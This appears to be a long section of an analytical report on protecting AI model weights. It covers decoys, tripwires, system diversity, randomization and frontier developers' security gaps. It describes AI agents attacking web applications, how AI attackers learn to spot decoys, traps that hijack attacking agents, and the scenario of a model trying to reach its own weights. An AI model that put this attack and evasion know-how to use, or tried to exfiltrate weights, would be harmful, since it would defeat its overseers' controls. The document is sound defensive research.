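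The main gap is in what the trials measured. The NCSC said that outcome-based metrics, which measure what decoys achieve, were lacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists five findings. None gives the number of intruders caught, false alarms or hours of work, or compares organizations that had decoys with similar ones that didn't. The results on finding intruders are therefore mostly the opinions of organizations that had signed up to try decoys. For evidence on whether attackers change their behavior, the NCSC pointed to earlier research.

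The next stage may produce better numbers. The NCSC plans to deploy at least 5,000 decoy systems on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organizations' networks and 200,000 in cloud services, along with two million tripwires. That is 100 tripwires for every decoy inside a network, which is consistent with tripwires taking much less work.

### Professional attackers on a simulated network

Controlled experiments can show what the British trials could not, because the researchers decide who faces decoys. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) described an experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers, people hired to test organizations' networks by attacking them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed how far the attackers got.

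Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of the same simulated network. They played a state-backed group that already had a foothold in a company and wanted to learn as much as possible about it. The network had 50 real machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked real in a scan but could not be broken into. They also warned some participants with decoys and some without that there might be deception on the network. This gave four groups, with 123 people in total in the analysis.

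| | No decoys, no warning (35 people) | No decoys, warning (28) | Decoys, no warning (30) | Decoys and warning (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks each person reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Average alerts for EternalBlue, a well-known Windows flaw | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| People who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Average minutes before first touching a decoy | n/a | n/a | 21 | 12 |
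| People who tried to log in to a decoy | n/a | n/a | 22 | 11 |

Decoys were most clearly successful at detection. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Decoys also used up these participants' time, drawing 52 percent of their commands that contained a machine's address.

The evidence that decoys stopped anyone is weaker. In a single day, with nobody defending the network, 6 of the 60 people who faced decoys took valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 who faced none. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Screen recordings showed that 17 of 58 people with decoys used EternalBlue successfully, compared with 21 of 62 without.

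Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups in many ways and left out pairwise comparisons that showed no significant difference. Several of the differences they published only just pass the threshold for significance. They also give an average of 1.4 successes for everyone who faced decoys, which is inconsistent with the higher averages they give for each of the two groups that did. The results are convincing mainly because most of the measures point the same way.

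A bigger problem with applying the result to a real company is that half the machines on the trial's network were fake. An intruder who tried five machines at random there would miss every decoy only about 3 percent of the time. In a company with 10,000 real machines and 50 decoys, the same intruder would miss them all about 98 percent of the time. To catch half of such intruders, the company would need about 1,500 decoys.

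State intruders don't choose machines at random, so an AI company could do better by concentrating its decoys around the machines that can read the weights. If there are 20 such machines, placing 20 decoys beside them would recreate the experiment's conditions where security matters most. But an intruder who gets that far is already close to the weights, which leaves defenders less time.

The participants also differed from a state team. They averaged nearly eight years of security experience but rated their own skill at breaking into networks at 2.9 out of 5. They worked alone for one day, although more than half said a typical job takes a week or longer, and they faced no penalty for getting caught. A team with a year to work can be much quieter. On the other hand, the decoys were crude and only answered scans. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect more realistic ones to work better. Even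 so, only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys in the trial.

A smaller experiment with a different kind of decoy had similar results. *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested machines that gave false responses to some of the attackers' commands. The attackers were computer specialists who had been assigned a theft. Fewer of those who faced the deception completed the theft, and those who did took longer. None of them knew about the deception in advance.

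### What suspicion does to an intruder

In the Tularosa study, the people who faced decoys and had been warned about them made the least progress, although a warning might be expected to make decoys less effective. One likely reason is that the warning made failed attacks harder to interpret. To an attacker who trusts the network, a failure may suggest that the tool was wrong or that someone has patched the machine. An attacker who suspects decoys must also consider that the machine may be fake and that more testing may only produce more alerts.

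Unwarned attackers tended to blame themselves or their tools when attacks failed. The screen recordings of unwarned participants who faced decoys contained 3,015 messages about failed EternalBlue attacks, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. Warned participants were instead too suspicious. The one who correctly spotted some decoys also mistook several real machines for decoys, and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

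Warned participants took an average of 175 minutes to aim an attack at their first real machine, compared with 129 for unwarned ones. The difference could be due to chance, and 46 minutes matters little to a team that has a year. If hesitation lengthened a months-long intrusion by the same proportion, it would add weeks, but nobody has shown that it does. The extra time also helps only if defenders are looking for the intruder during it.

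Warned people touched their first decoy after 12 minutes, compared with 21 for unwarned people, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think they went looking for the deception. Warned people were also half as likely to try logging in to a decoy. The researchers count this as lost progress for the attackers, and it may be. But attackers who suspect a machine is a decoy and leave it alone would also make fewer login attempts, and a login attempt is one of the more serious alerts a defender can get.

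The warning alone had no statistically significant effect. Some participants who got a warning but no decoys still blamed decoys for their failures, and one complained of a day spent "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere." The researchers suspect that their simulated network had too few oddities that an attacker could mistake for a trap. For now, a company shouldn't rely on warning attackers about decoys it hasn't deployed.

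A company that does have decoys may still gain by saying so. About 90 percent of organizations in the British trials preferred not to advertise theirs, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Tularosa results suggest that a general statement would do little harm when the intruders are human, and might slow them down. The statement should leave out which product the company uses and where the decoys are, since Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect such details to make decoys less effective.

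### When the attacker is an AI agent

Intruders now hand parts of their work to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out an attack with little human direction. One example is ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July 2026. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both spies and criminals were using it by late August.

Researchers tested decoys against ARTEX and Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. The targets were web applications with real flaws that the defenders had not fixed. Before each attack, AI agents read the application's code and planned fake pages and fake keys for it, which cost about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. During the attack, if a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a spot the plan had marked as risky, a router sent everything from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application from then on.

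| Attacker and tasks | Real target broken into, no decoys | Real target broken into, with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 defended ARTEX runs in the middle row were invalid, so the zero there is out of 31. In about half of ARTEX's runs against defended applications, its attack succeeded, but against the decoy copy. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 runs, so a spy relying on it would sometimes have stolen a fake.

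Moving the attacker to a copy may explain much of this success. Roh and colleagues also describe two systems from other researchers that leave the real flaw within reach and rely on the attacker choosing the bait. AgentTrap, which puts decoys beside the flaw, reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. AgentSnare, which draws agents into a fake machine, allowed no successful attacks on the real target across 15 tasks. Each team ran its own tests, so the results are only roughly comparable.

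Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, describes a test in which decoys beside the real path had no effect. A small AI model found a real key that the service was leaking, used it to export the protected records, and never touched a decoy. There was only one session for each type of decoy, so the result is anecdotal, but it shows why placement matters, because an agent that has already found a working key has no reason to explore.

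The main reason to doubt that Roh and colleagues' results would carry over to a state intruder is that their attackers had to discover each flaw during the attack, and the searching gave them away. An intruder who already has a zero-day could use it in the first request, before doing anything suspicious. The researchers say the remaining risk is requests that reach the real target before the router reacts. An attacker who changes identity would also start again as an unknown visitor.

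How well AI attackers spot decoys seems to depend heavily on what they know. In tests reported in *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), AI attackers identified 19 percent of decoys unprompted and 97 percent when they had counter-deception knowledge. Both conditions used the same models, so an attacker can get better at spotting decoys without a newer model. A state could supply counter-deception knowledge, and a company should assume it will.

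A general warning helps an AI attacker much less. Roh and colleagues told all their attackers to be skeptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but ARTEX still reported fakes as real. In five runs, it labeled one planted item a decoy and reported another as genuine. Roh and colleagues also cite questionnaire research in which agents kept acting on traps they reported recognizing.

None of these studies set out to compare older models with newer ones. Traps that hide instructions meant to take control of the attacking agent do look likely to lose their effect as models improve. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. An ordinary planted key works if the attacker believes it might be real, so it does not depend on the agent obeying hidden instructions.

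Legitimate AI agents could push the false-alarm rate above the low figure calculated earlier. Ghifiardi gave one the correct key, but it fetched a planted key from a page it had no need to visit, used that instead and lost its access. An AI developer may have thousands of agents working in its code, so it should expect such false alarms. The developer may be unable to tell at first whether an agent that tries a planted key is overeager or is a model trying to get at its own weights. Suspending the agent for a few minutes while someone investigates is reasonable in both cases.

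A cutoff like this can be automatic. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an attacker logged in to a decoy while holding a valid key to the real service. The system refused the attacker's next request for data within about 0.3 seconds of the login, while a legitimate user completed all 100 of their requests. In 0.3 seconds, an intruder could copy less than 0.4 GB over an unrestricted ten-gigabit connection. Automatic cutoff therefore removes much of the need for someone to be awake when the alarm goes off, provided the intruder touches the decoy before starting to copy. However, every false alarm interrupts somebody's work, which is why Ghifiardi cut access for only 15 minutes at a time.

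### What silence from a decoy is worth

Most of the time a decoy produces no alerts, and its owner has to judge how likely it is that an intruder is present anyway. Suppose a security chief thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an intruder is inside the network, and that an intruder would have a 50 percent chance of touching a decoy within six months. Six months without an alert should then lower the estimate to about 5 percent. If the intruder can recognize the decoys and has only a 5 percent chance of touching one, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5 percent. If someone changed the logging system in the second month and alerts stopped arriving, the lack of alerts since then is not evidence either way.

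The security chief sees the same empty screen in all three cases, so a badly made decoy can mislead its owner. This is why the NCSC put so much emphasis on configuration. Unlike a broken lock, which can be discovered by pushing the door, a broken decoy looks exactly like one that no intruder has touched. It can also break without anyone editing it, because the network around it keeps changing.

The remedy is to set off each decoy on purpose. A script could try every planted key once a week and report any that failed to raise an alarm. This check is separate from the weekend test of whether staff respond, and it takes almost no work after the first day. It doesn't help against an intruder who recognizes the decoys, so the security chief should still treat a lack of alarms as weak evidence that no one has broken in.

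Bad setup can also hide an intruder among too many alerts. In the Tularosa study, each unwarned participant triggered about 12,000 decoy alerts in a day, and each warned one nearly 20,000, largely because scanning a network touches many machines. If each alert were sent as a separate message, it would be hard to pick out an attempted login from the scanning around it. The company needs to group the alerts by source and send one urgent message.

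### Whether decoys need a mature host

None of these studies varied how well the host organization did its basic security as a whole.

| Study | Attackers | Host | Did the host's basic security vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC trials | Whoever attacked the participants | 121 organizations | Presumably, but none of the five findings compares them by maturity |
| Tularosa | 123 red-teamers | One simulated network | No |
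| Moonraker | Computer specialists | One virtual network | No |
| Ghifiardi | Small AI models | One mock service | Only one leak, open or closed |
| Roh and colleagues | Opus 4.8 and ARTEX | Web applications with known flaws | No |

The claim that decoys are worthwhile only once basic security is mature therefore rests on judgment, including that of the practitioners RAND interviewed. Their judgment deserves weight, but two of the studies count against the strictest version of the claim. In the Tularosa study, several machines were left unpatched against EternalBlue, and decoys still exposed every attacker who faced them. Roh and colleagues protected unpatched applications.

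Ghifiardi comes closest to a direct test, with 60 sessions in which a small AI model tried to steal records. The service leaked a real key in 20 sessions and a planted key in its place in another 20. In the remaining 20, the leak was closed.

| Set-up | Sessions in which the model stole the records | Sessions in which the defense cut the model off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak open | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
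| Leak closed, planted key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all of the prevention, and the planted key added detection. This is good evidence for fixing a known weakness before planting anything near it, but much weaker evidence about a state intruder, because the experiment had only one weakness and the instructions told the model where to look. Once the leak was closed, a decoy had nothing left to prevent. A state that finds one route closed tries another, and a defender who has cut it off once knows to expect another attempt.

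The experiment also had no fourth group with a planted key and the leak still open. Such a group would show whether a decoy helps a company that lacks basic security. Ghifiardi's anecdote about the model that ignored the decoys suggests that it might not, but the anecdote came from a separate test with a different model and task.

A proper test would compare well-run and untidy networks, with decoys in half of each kind. Researchers would build copies of a network like an AI developer's, with a marked file standing in for the weights. The well-run copies would have prompt patching, separate networks and complete logs, and the others would be as untidy as a fast-growing start-up's network. Professional attackers would get several weeks rather than a day, and a live security team that didn't know when to expect them would answer the alarms. The main result would be whether the attackers got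 the file out before the defenders removed them. The researchers would also record how many hours each measure took to set up and run, so that a short-staffed company could see how much protection a month of work would add.

The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 90 percent of attempted thefts succeeded on the untidy network with or without decoys, and that decoys cut the rate from 60 to 30 percent on the well-run one. The researchers would need about 55 attempts in each of the four groups, or 220 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that decoys helped more on the well-run network. The Tularosa study analyzed data from 123 people. AI agents could do a first round cheaply (Roh and colleagues planned 300 runs for a single paper), and human teams could then repeat the comparisons that looked most important.

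The advice to wait for maturity before using decoys would be wrong if decoys reduced theft about equally on both networks, and right if they helped only on the well-run one. Based on the studies so far, the answer may be in between, since decoys seem to help even a badly run network when they lie on the intruder's route and an alarm reliably leads to a cutoff. The researchers could check this by making the cutoff automatic in half of the runs.

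The NCSC could run a rougher version in real organizations, because it already plans to hand out two million tripwires. It could score each participant's basic security at the start, randomly assign half to receive tripwires now and half to wait six months, and send testers to break into both groups. The trial would cost little more than the rollout, and comparing how long the testers went undetected in each group would supply the outcome measures the first trials lacked.

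## When diversity and randomization protect a secret and when they expose it

Diversity can make theft easier, which decoys seldom do. Suppose a developer keeps its weights on one kind of server, and an intruder has a 10 percent chance of breaking in within a year. The developer then adds two other kinds, each just as hard to break into, and puts a full copy of the weights on each kind. One flaw no longer exposes every server, but the thief needs only one copy and now has three separate chances to get it.

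### Copies side by side and barriers in a row

If three different kinds of server each hold the secret and each have an independent 10 percent chance of being breached, the chance that none is breached is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, so the chance of a theft is about 27 percent. If the three servers were identical and shared one flaw, the chance of a theft would stay at 10 percent.

The same three products protect the weights well if an intruder has to get through each in turn, for example a firewall, then a login gateway, then the weight store. The chance of passing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.

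A developer can also use diversity to protect a stored copy of the weights by splitting its decryption key among three different platforms, so that any two can rebuild it. A thief then has to break into two of them, which has a 2.8 percent chance. This suits backups but doesn't help on a server that is running the model, because the server needs the decrypted weights.

Developers usually end up with the side-by-side arrangement for reasons other than security. They rent computers from several cloud companies, or run a model on several types of chip, because one supplier can't provide enough or because competition keeps prices down. Each cloud has its own administrators and login system, and each type of chip needs its own drivers. This variety keeps the service running if one cloud fails, but every platform that holds the weights is another place to steal them.

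The platforms are rarely equally secure, and the weakest matters most. If the chance of theft is 5 percent on one cloud and 10 percent on another, the chance of a theft from at least one is 14.5 percent. Adding a third cloud with a 30 percent chance raises the total to 40 percent. A developer can limit the damage by keeping its most capable model on the one or two platforms it trusts most and running smaller models on the others.

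The developer can also put the same extra barrier in front of every copy. Suppose an intruder on any of the three clouds in the first example must also defeat an output limit, with a 10 percent chance of success. If all the clouds use the same limiter product, the chance of a theft falls from 27 percent to 2.7 percent. Three different products would give about 3 percent, so the developer gains nothing here by using them.

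### Barriers that fail together

The figures for successive barriers assume that each barrier fails independently, but real barriers often share weaknesses. Two firewalls from different companies may contain the same open-source library, or one administrator may manage both with the same password.

The correlation ρ measures how strongly two barriers fail together. At 0 they fail independently, and at 1 they always fail together. If each barrier fails with probability p, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the probability for independent barriers, and the second is what shared causes add. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, more than five times the 0.01 for independent barriers. An intruder who has passed the first barrier then has a 55 percent chance of passing the second.

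A correlation of 0.5 can be modeled as barriers that hold or fail together half the time and are independent the other half. This model gives the same formula for two barriers and extends it to three.

| What the thief must break, out of three platforms | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one (full copies side by side) | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| Any two (split key) | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| All three (barriers in a row) | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

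A developer building successive barriers around a secret should make them as different as it can, so that a single flaw is less likely to defeat them all. If it must keep several copies of the secret, they are safer on identical, well-maintained systems, because an attacker needs only one copy and different systems could offer more ways to get it.

Adding barriers does little once they share a weakness. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, adding a third barrier lowers the chance of a theft only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent. Halving the correlation between two barriers instead, perhaps by giving them separate administrators, lowers it to 3.25 percent.

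The attacker can also make failures correlated between products that share no flaw. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an intelligence service has a tool that gets through any given barrier half the time, and that it can't get through at all without the tool. Each barrier then has a 10 percent chance of being breached, and the chance that two are both breached is 5 percent, almost as high as at ρ = 0.5. A developer can't remove this correlation by choosing its suppliers carefully.

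### Two, four and eight layers

RAND counts a security layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if an attacker had completely undermined all the others. Reviewers test each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system as having failed. Two firewalls that trust the same administrator account don't meet this definition, even if different vendors made them.

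RAND sets two layers at SL3 because attackers occasionally have a zero-day or a new technique. It raises the number to four at SL4, because state groups probably have many zero-days, and to eight at SL5, because the strongest states can keep producing them. RAND gives no probabilities, but the doubling makes sense if each layer is weaker against a stronger attacker.

| Chance of breaking each layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
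|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 32% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 56% | 31% | 10% | 1% |

Eight independent layers can keep the chance of a theft at 1 percent even if the attacker is more likely than not to break any single one. But independence may be hard to achieve, and with a correlation of only 0.1 between layers, the chance would be 6.5 percent. Doubling the layers to 16 would reduce it only to 5.6 percent.

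RAND reports that a single zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Four at the top price would use up the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation, while eight would cost 2 percent of an OC5 budget. These prices overstate the protection, because states find many flaws themselves and can keep them for a long time. RAND cites a median of five years before an outsider finds a flaw that an exploit developer already knows. It also warns that monitoring software and a modest number of layers may work against an attacker with two zero-days but not against one with 50.

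The best way to make barriers less likely to fail together is often to use different kinds of barrier rather than different brands. A zero-day in a firewall doesn't help an attacker get past a cable that can carry only a little data, or a rule that two people must approve each copy. The two encryption devices that Thiergart and colleagues require on links between sites protect against a flaw in one brand, but one stolen administrator password might open both.

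### How often different systems share flaws

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, counted the flaws that 11 operating systems shared with one another between 1994 and 2011. Debian shared none with Windows Server 2008, but it shared 66 of its 213 flaws with Red Hat, which is also a version of Linux. Windows Server 2008 shared 282 of its 334 flaws with Windows Server 2003, so an intruder who knew a random flaw in the 2008 edition had an 84 percent chance of finding it in the 2003 edition too.

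Few flaws affected many systems. One flaw in the way computers manage network connections affected six of the 11 systems, but attackers could use it only to interrupt a service. Another, in a remote-login program, let attackers run commands on four systems. These counts may overstate the overlap, because one attack may not work on every system listed under the same database entry.

They may also understate it for Linux. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, point out that the US flaw database lists the Linux kernel, the core of the system, as a separate product, so the earlier study may have missed its flaws. When they included the kernel, they found that Ubuntu and Novell's version of Linux shared 330 flaws between 2012 and 2017, about four fifths of Novell's total. Windows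 shared none with the other five systems they studied.

Mixing Windows and Linux would therefore give the most independence, but Gorbenko and colleagues note that it causes compatibility problems, so engineers often choose systems from one family, even though that kind of diversity helps least. An AI developer whose chips and software run on Linux would have the same compatibility problems.

They also calculated what happens when three versions of Linux run the same service side by side and compare their answers. An intruder has to disable all three to stop the service, control two to corrupt an answer, and control only one to read the data. The table counts the flaws that an intruder could use over the network for each purpose.

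| Systems in use | Flaws that could stop the service | Flaws that could corrupt data | Flaws that could expose data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novell only | 145 | 91 | 99 |
| Red Hat only | 354 | 267 | 275 |
| Ubuntu only | 496 | 335 | 336 |
| All three | 24 | 99 | 577 |

Running all three is excellent for keeping a service available but the worst option for keeping a secret. Gorbenko and colleagues advise against it where confidentiality is critical. These systems are now old, and the number of flaws doesn't give the probability of theft, since attackers use only a small share of them. But the pattern results from running the systems together, so it should hold for newer ones too.

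Diversity also reduces failures less than it would if products failed independently, even when they share no code. In an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than chance predicted, although Garcia and colleagues add that these joint failures were still fairly rare. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a 1999 comparison of Unix-like operating systems in which even the two most different had a 9.7 percent exposure to failing together on system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. These were reliability failures, which are easier to count than break-ins, so they give only a rough idea of how correlated the failures of two security barriers would be.

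### Variants written by AI, and flaws found by AI

Writing several versions of a program used to cost too much for most companies. *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) used AI models to rewrite, one function at a time, programs that keep copies of a service in agreement. Such a program can typically run on four servers that vote, so the service survives an intruder taking over one server unless the same flaw lets the intruder into the others. The models replaced up to 65 percent of the code with versions that passed the tests and differed from the original once compiled. About one in five rewrites by a commercial model and one in 15 by freely available models passed every check.

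The rewriting also removed three known security flaws without any hint from the researchers. However, Vogel and colleagues could not show that the remaining flaws in different versions are independent, and they treat this as an open question. Diversity also helps services that need correct answers more than it helps protect secrets, because a thief can try to steal the weights from any of four voting servers that all hold them.

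AI-written versions may be weak in similar ways. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that in Python, AI models produced more security flaws than people did, but about the same number of types. One type, which lets an attacker run system commands, appeared 10,908 and 13,419 times in code from two models and 2,243 times in human code. Two versions with the same type of flaw may have it in different places, so an intruder would still have to find each one. But a tool that is good at finding that type could find both.

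Such tools are improving quickly. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) describes an AI system that found 146 previously unknown flaws in real software packages. Vogel and colleagues mention that AI has found old flaws in Firefox, OpenBSD and ffmpeg, which experts had studied for years.

If such tools doubled the intruder's chance of breaking each platform to 20 percent, the chance of stealing at least one of three side-by-side copies would rise from 27 to 49 percent, and the chance of passing three independent barriers would rise from 0.1 to 0.8 percent. The risk with barriers would grow by a larger factor but would still be about 60 times smaller than the risk with copies. The greater danger to barriers is that one tool may work on all of them, which would make their failures more correlated.

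Before relying on their barriers, defenders can search them for flaws with the same tools. This is manageable for the two or three products that guard the weights, but a company with dozens of different systems could not search and repair each one as thoroughly.

### What randomization bought in tests

Randomization makes a flaw harder to exploit but doesn't remove it, as Vogel and colleagues point out about techniques that shuffle a program's layout in memory.

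*MTD-Playground* (2026) measured this for network routes by running multi-stage attacks on small networks built to resemble a company's, while the defender changed traffic paths at regular intervals. When the paths changed frequently, 4 to 20 percent of attacks succeeded, and an attack took 160 to 311 seconds to complete.

But intruders who fail can try again. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once 34 percent of the time at the lower rate and 89 percent at the higher one. An operation that lasts a year also gives intruders far more time to retry than an attack that lasts five minutes. Randomization therefore helps most when a failed attempt alerts someone who removes the intruder before the next one.

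The changes also have to be unpredictable. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) examines cloud services that switch between several configurations so that an outsider can't tell which is active. Even if the configurations look almost identical from outside, a fixed rotation with a known starting point can reveal which one is running. The paper's experiments gave the observer only response times and did not include an attacker who timed probes around the switches, as a state intruder might well do.

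Moving a secret between different platforms has a more serious problem, which is that an intruder who has a flaw in just one of them can wait for the secret to arrive. If the weights spend a month on each of three kinds of server, the chance of a theft over the whole rotation is the same 27 percent as for three copies side by side. Moving the weights between identical servers and rebuilding each one before use avoids this, and also removes an intruder waiting on the old server. But every move sends a full copy across the network, so frequent moves may reduce security overall. Changing the addresses of the servers around the weights, or the hours when staff search for intruders, doesn't require moving the weights.

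### What diversity costs to run

Gorbenko and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of the extra patching. Between 2012 and 2017, researchers disclosed 415 flaws in Novell's Linux, 560 in Red Hat and 1,034 in Ubuntu. A company running all three had to deal with 2,009 entries, compared with 415 for Novell's alone, because a shared flaw needs a separate update on each system. At an hour each, the extra 1,594 entries would have taken about 266 hours a year over those six years. Across all software, the number of recorded flaws rose from about 18,000 in 2017 to 48,150 in 2025, and the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. If flaws in these three systems increased at the same rate, the extra work would have been about 700 hours in 2025 and would be nearly 1,500 in 2026, which is most of one person's working year.

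A large developer can afford that, but its staff can't install an update before the supplier issues it. Across the six years, the average wait between disclosure and a fix was 89 days for Ubuntu and 130 for Red Hat, although the method somewhat overstates delays. On an average day, the three systems together had 46 publicly known, unfixed flaws that could expose data, while the pair with the fewest had about 30.

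Configuration mistakes may be a bigger problem than patching. A developer that uses three clouds, two types of chip and two versions of its serving software has 12 combinations to set up and test. If each has a 2 percent chance a year of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is about 22 percent. More variety also means more changes, and *6 Ideas for a Protean Information Security Architecture*, a short essay by a security practitioner, observes that many flaws seem to come from failing to make changes safely and on time.

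Variety also makes intrusions harder to spot. When a server on one cloud starts sending more data than usual, staff have to work out whether the cause is an intruder, a new chip driver or an ordinary difference between clouds. The State Department caught the 2023 email theft partly because its team had spent three years learning what unusual mailbox activity looked like. A team that watches several platforms takes longer to learn what unusual activity looks like on any of them.

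People who favor diversity reply that automation now does much of this work. A program can apply the same rules to every cloud, install updates and report any server that differs from its approved settings. AI can also write and test the variants. Vogel and colleagues needed about five hours to adapt their system to two more programs, and they say the system cuts the cost of diversification by orders of magnitude compared with writing versions by hand. They suggest discarding all old variants and generating new ones after a major change.

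The reply is strong on patching and routine configuration, but automation can bring back the shared weakness that diversity was meant to remove. If one management tool controls both barriers, an intruder who takes over the tool can open both. A 2 percent chance of such a takeover raises the chance of passing two otherwise independent barriers from 1 to about 3 percent. A developer can keep most of the savings by automating everything except the few barriers around the weights, which it would manage with separate tools and staff. Testers can check the separation by starting with full control of the main management tool and seeing which barriers still stop them.

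## Where frontier developers stand, and what further effort buys

How much a developer gains from any of these measures depends on the defenses it already has. Anthropic has described its defenses, and some of their gaps, in enough detail to show where one frontier developer stood in 2026. It does not claim that these defenses would stop a determined state.

### Which attackers developers say they can stop

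Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, a scale of its own that differs from RAND's security levels despite the similar name. In the Risk Report it published in February 2026, Anthropic said that its level 3 protections (ASL-3) defend model weights against most non-state attackers, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded three groups:

- state programs that target the company specifically, for example with new attack methods or recruited insiders
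- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing
- insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it

RAND expects a system at SL3 to stop insiders, so ASL-3 promises somewhat less than SL3.

In August 2026, Anthropic repeated that state attackers with new zero-days were out of scope and added that no frontier developer can stop them yet, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' networks, so its claim about them is partly a guess, but it agrees with an earlier guess from outside the company. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on Anthropic's security, put most labs between SL2 and SL3.

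*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety policies like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy sets its security targets in RAND's terms, from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's policy from the same year calls for stronger security controls as models become more capable. Both policies are commitments about what the company will do when a model reaches some threshold, so they are poor evidence of the security it has now.

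Anthropic's own security targets fall short of what it thinks the industry needs. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because a developer that stopped to improve its security while others carried on would lose ground to the least careful ones. It does promise at least ASL-3 protection for weapons-capable models.

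### Which measures Anthropic names

The February report lists ten notable controls on the weights. Sorted by the kinds of measure compared here, they lean heavily toward basic security.

| Kind of measure | Anthropic's controls |
|---|---|
| Basic security | Only approved software runs on employees' devices; hardware security keys; only approved devices can log in; hourly re-login for privileged cloud accounts; segmentation; central logs with automatic anomaly detection; refusal of sensitive requests from unapproved networks |
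| Limits on access and copying | Output limits; a second employee's approval before anyone gets access to the weights; a block on saving weights to storage outside the company's control |
| Decoys and tripwires | None |
| Diversity and randomization | None |

Decoys aren't on this list, which is only weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use them. In 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, and a company has little reason to tell intruders about its decoys. An early edition of its policy called for honeypots at ASL-3, but the company has since dropped fixed lists of required controls because it found them too rigid. It may well run decoys, but it doesn't rely on them when it explains why its weights are safe.

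Output limits come first on the list. Anthropic said that setting them up forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection and response. The February description states only that the limits make stealing a multi-terabyte model slower and easier to detect. It gives no rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. The blogger at ai.rud.is adds that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls in the August edition without revealing which six.

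In May 2026 Anthropic put basic security ahead of a more ambitious project, a first study of isolated networks that it had planned to finish that month. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) explains that it moved the deadline to the end of September so that the same resources could go into "leveling up across the board", a long list of ordinary improvements. It expected more safety from getting many small things right, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

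Anthropic didn't publish the analysis behind this choice, but the people who made it knew where its gaps were. The company also didn't abandon the other project. According to its archive page *Previous goals* (2026), by October it had built small prototypes to measure how much productivity its staff would lose under extreme security, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

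Anthropic aims to finish a strong majority of the ordinary improvements by July 1, 2027, but it thinks AI systems could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the models that most need protection will exist before the work is done.

### Gaps that came to light in 2026

None of Anthropic's published incidents from this period involved stolen weights. They do show which kinds of gap a well-funded developer still has.

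Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in late March, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could open at public web addresses. In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labeling suppliers had exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets programs use a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, but they never reached its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company learned of this from an outside tip.

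Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is a good response to a stolen key. But a thief copying model weights over an unrestricted ten-gigabit-per-second connection could have taken nearly seven terabytes in that time.

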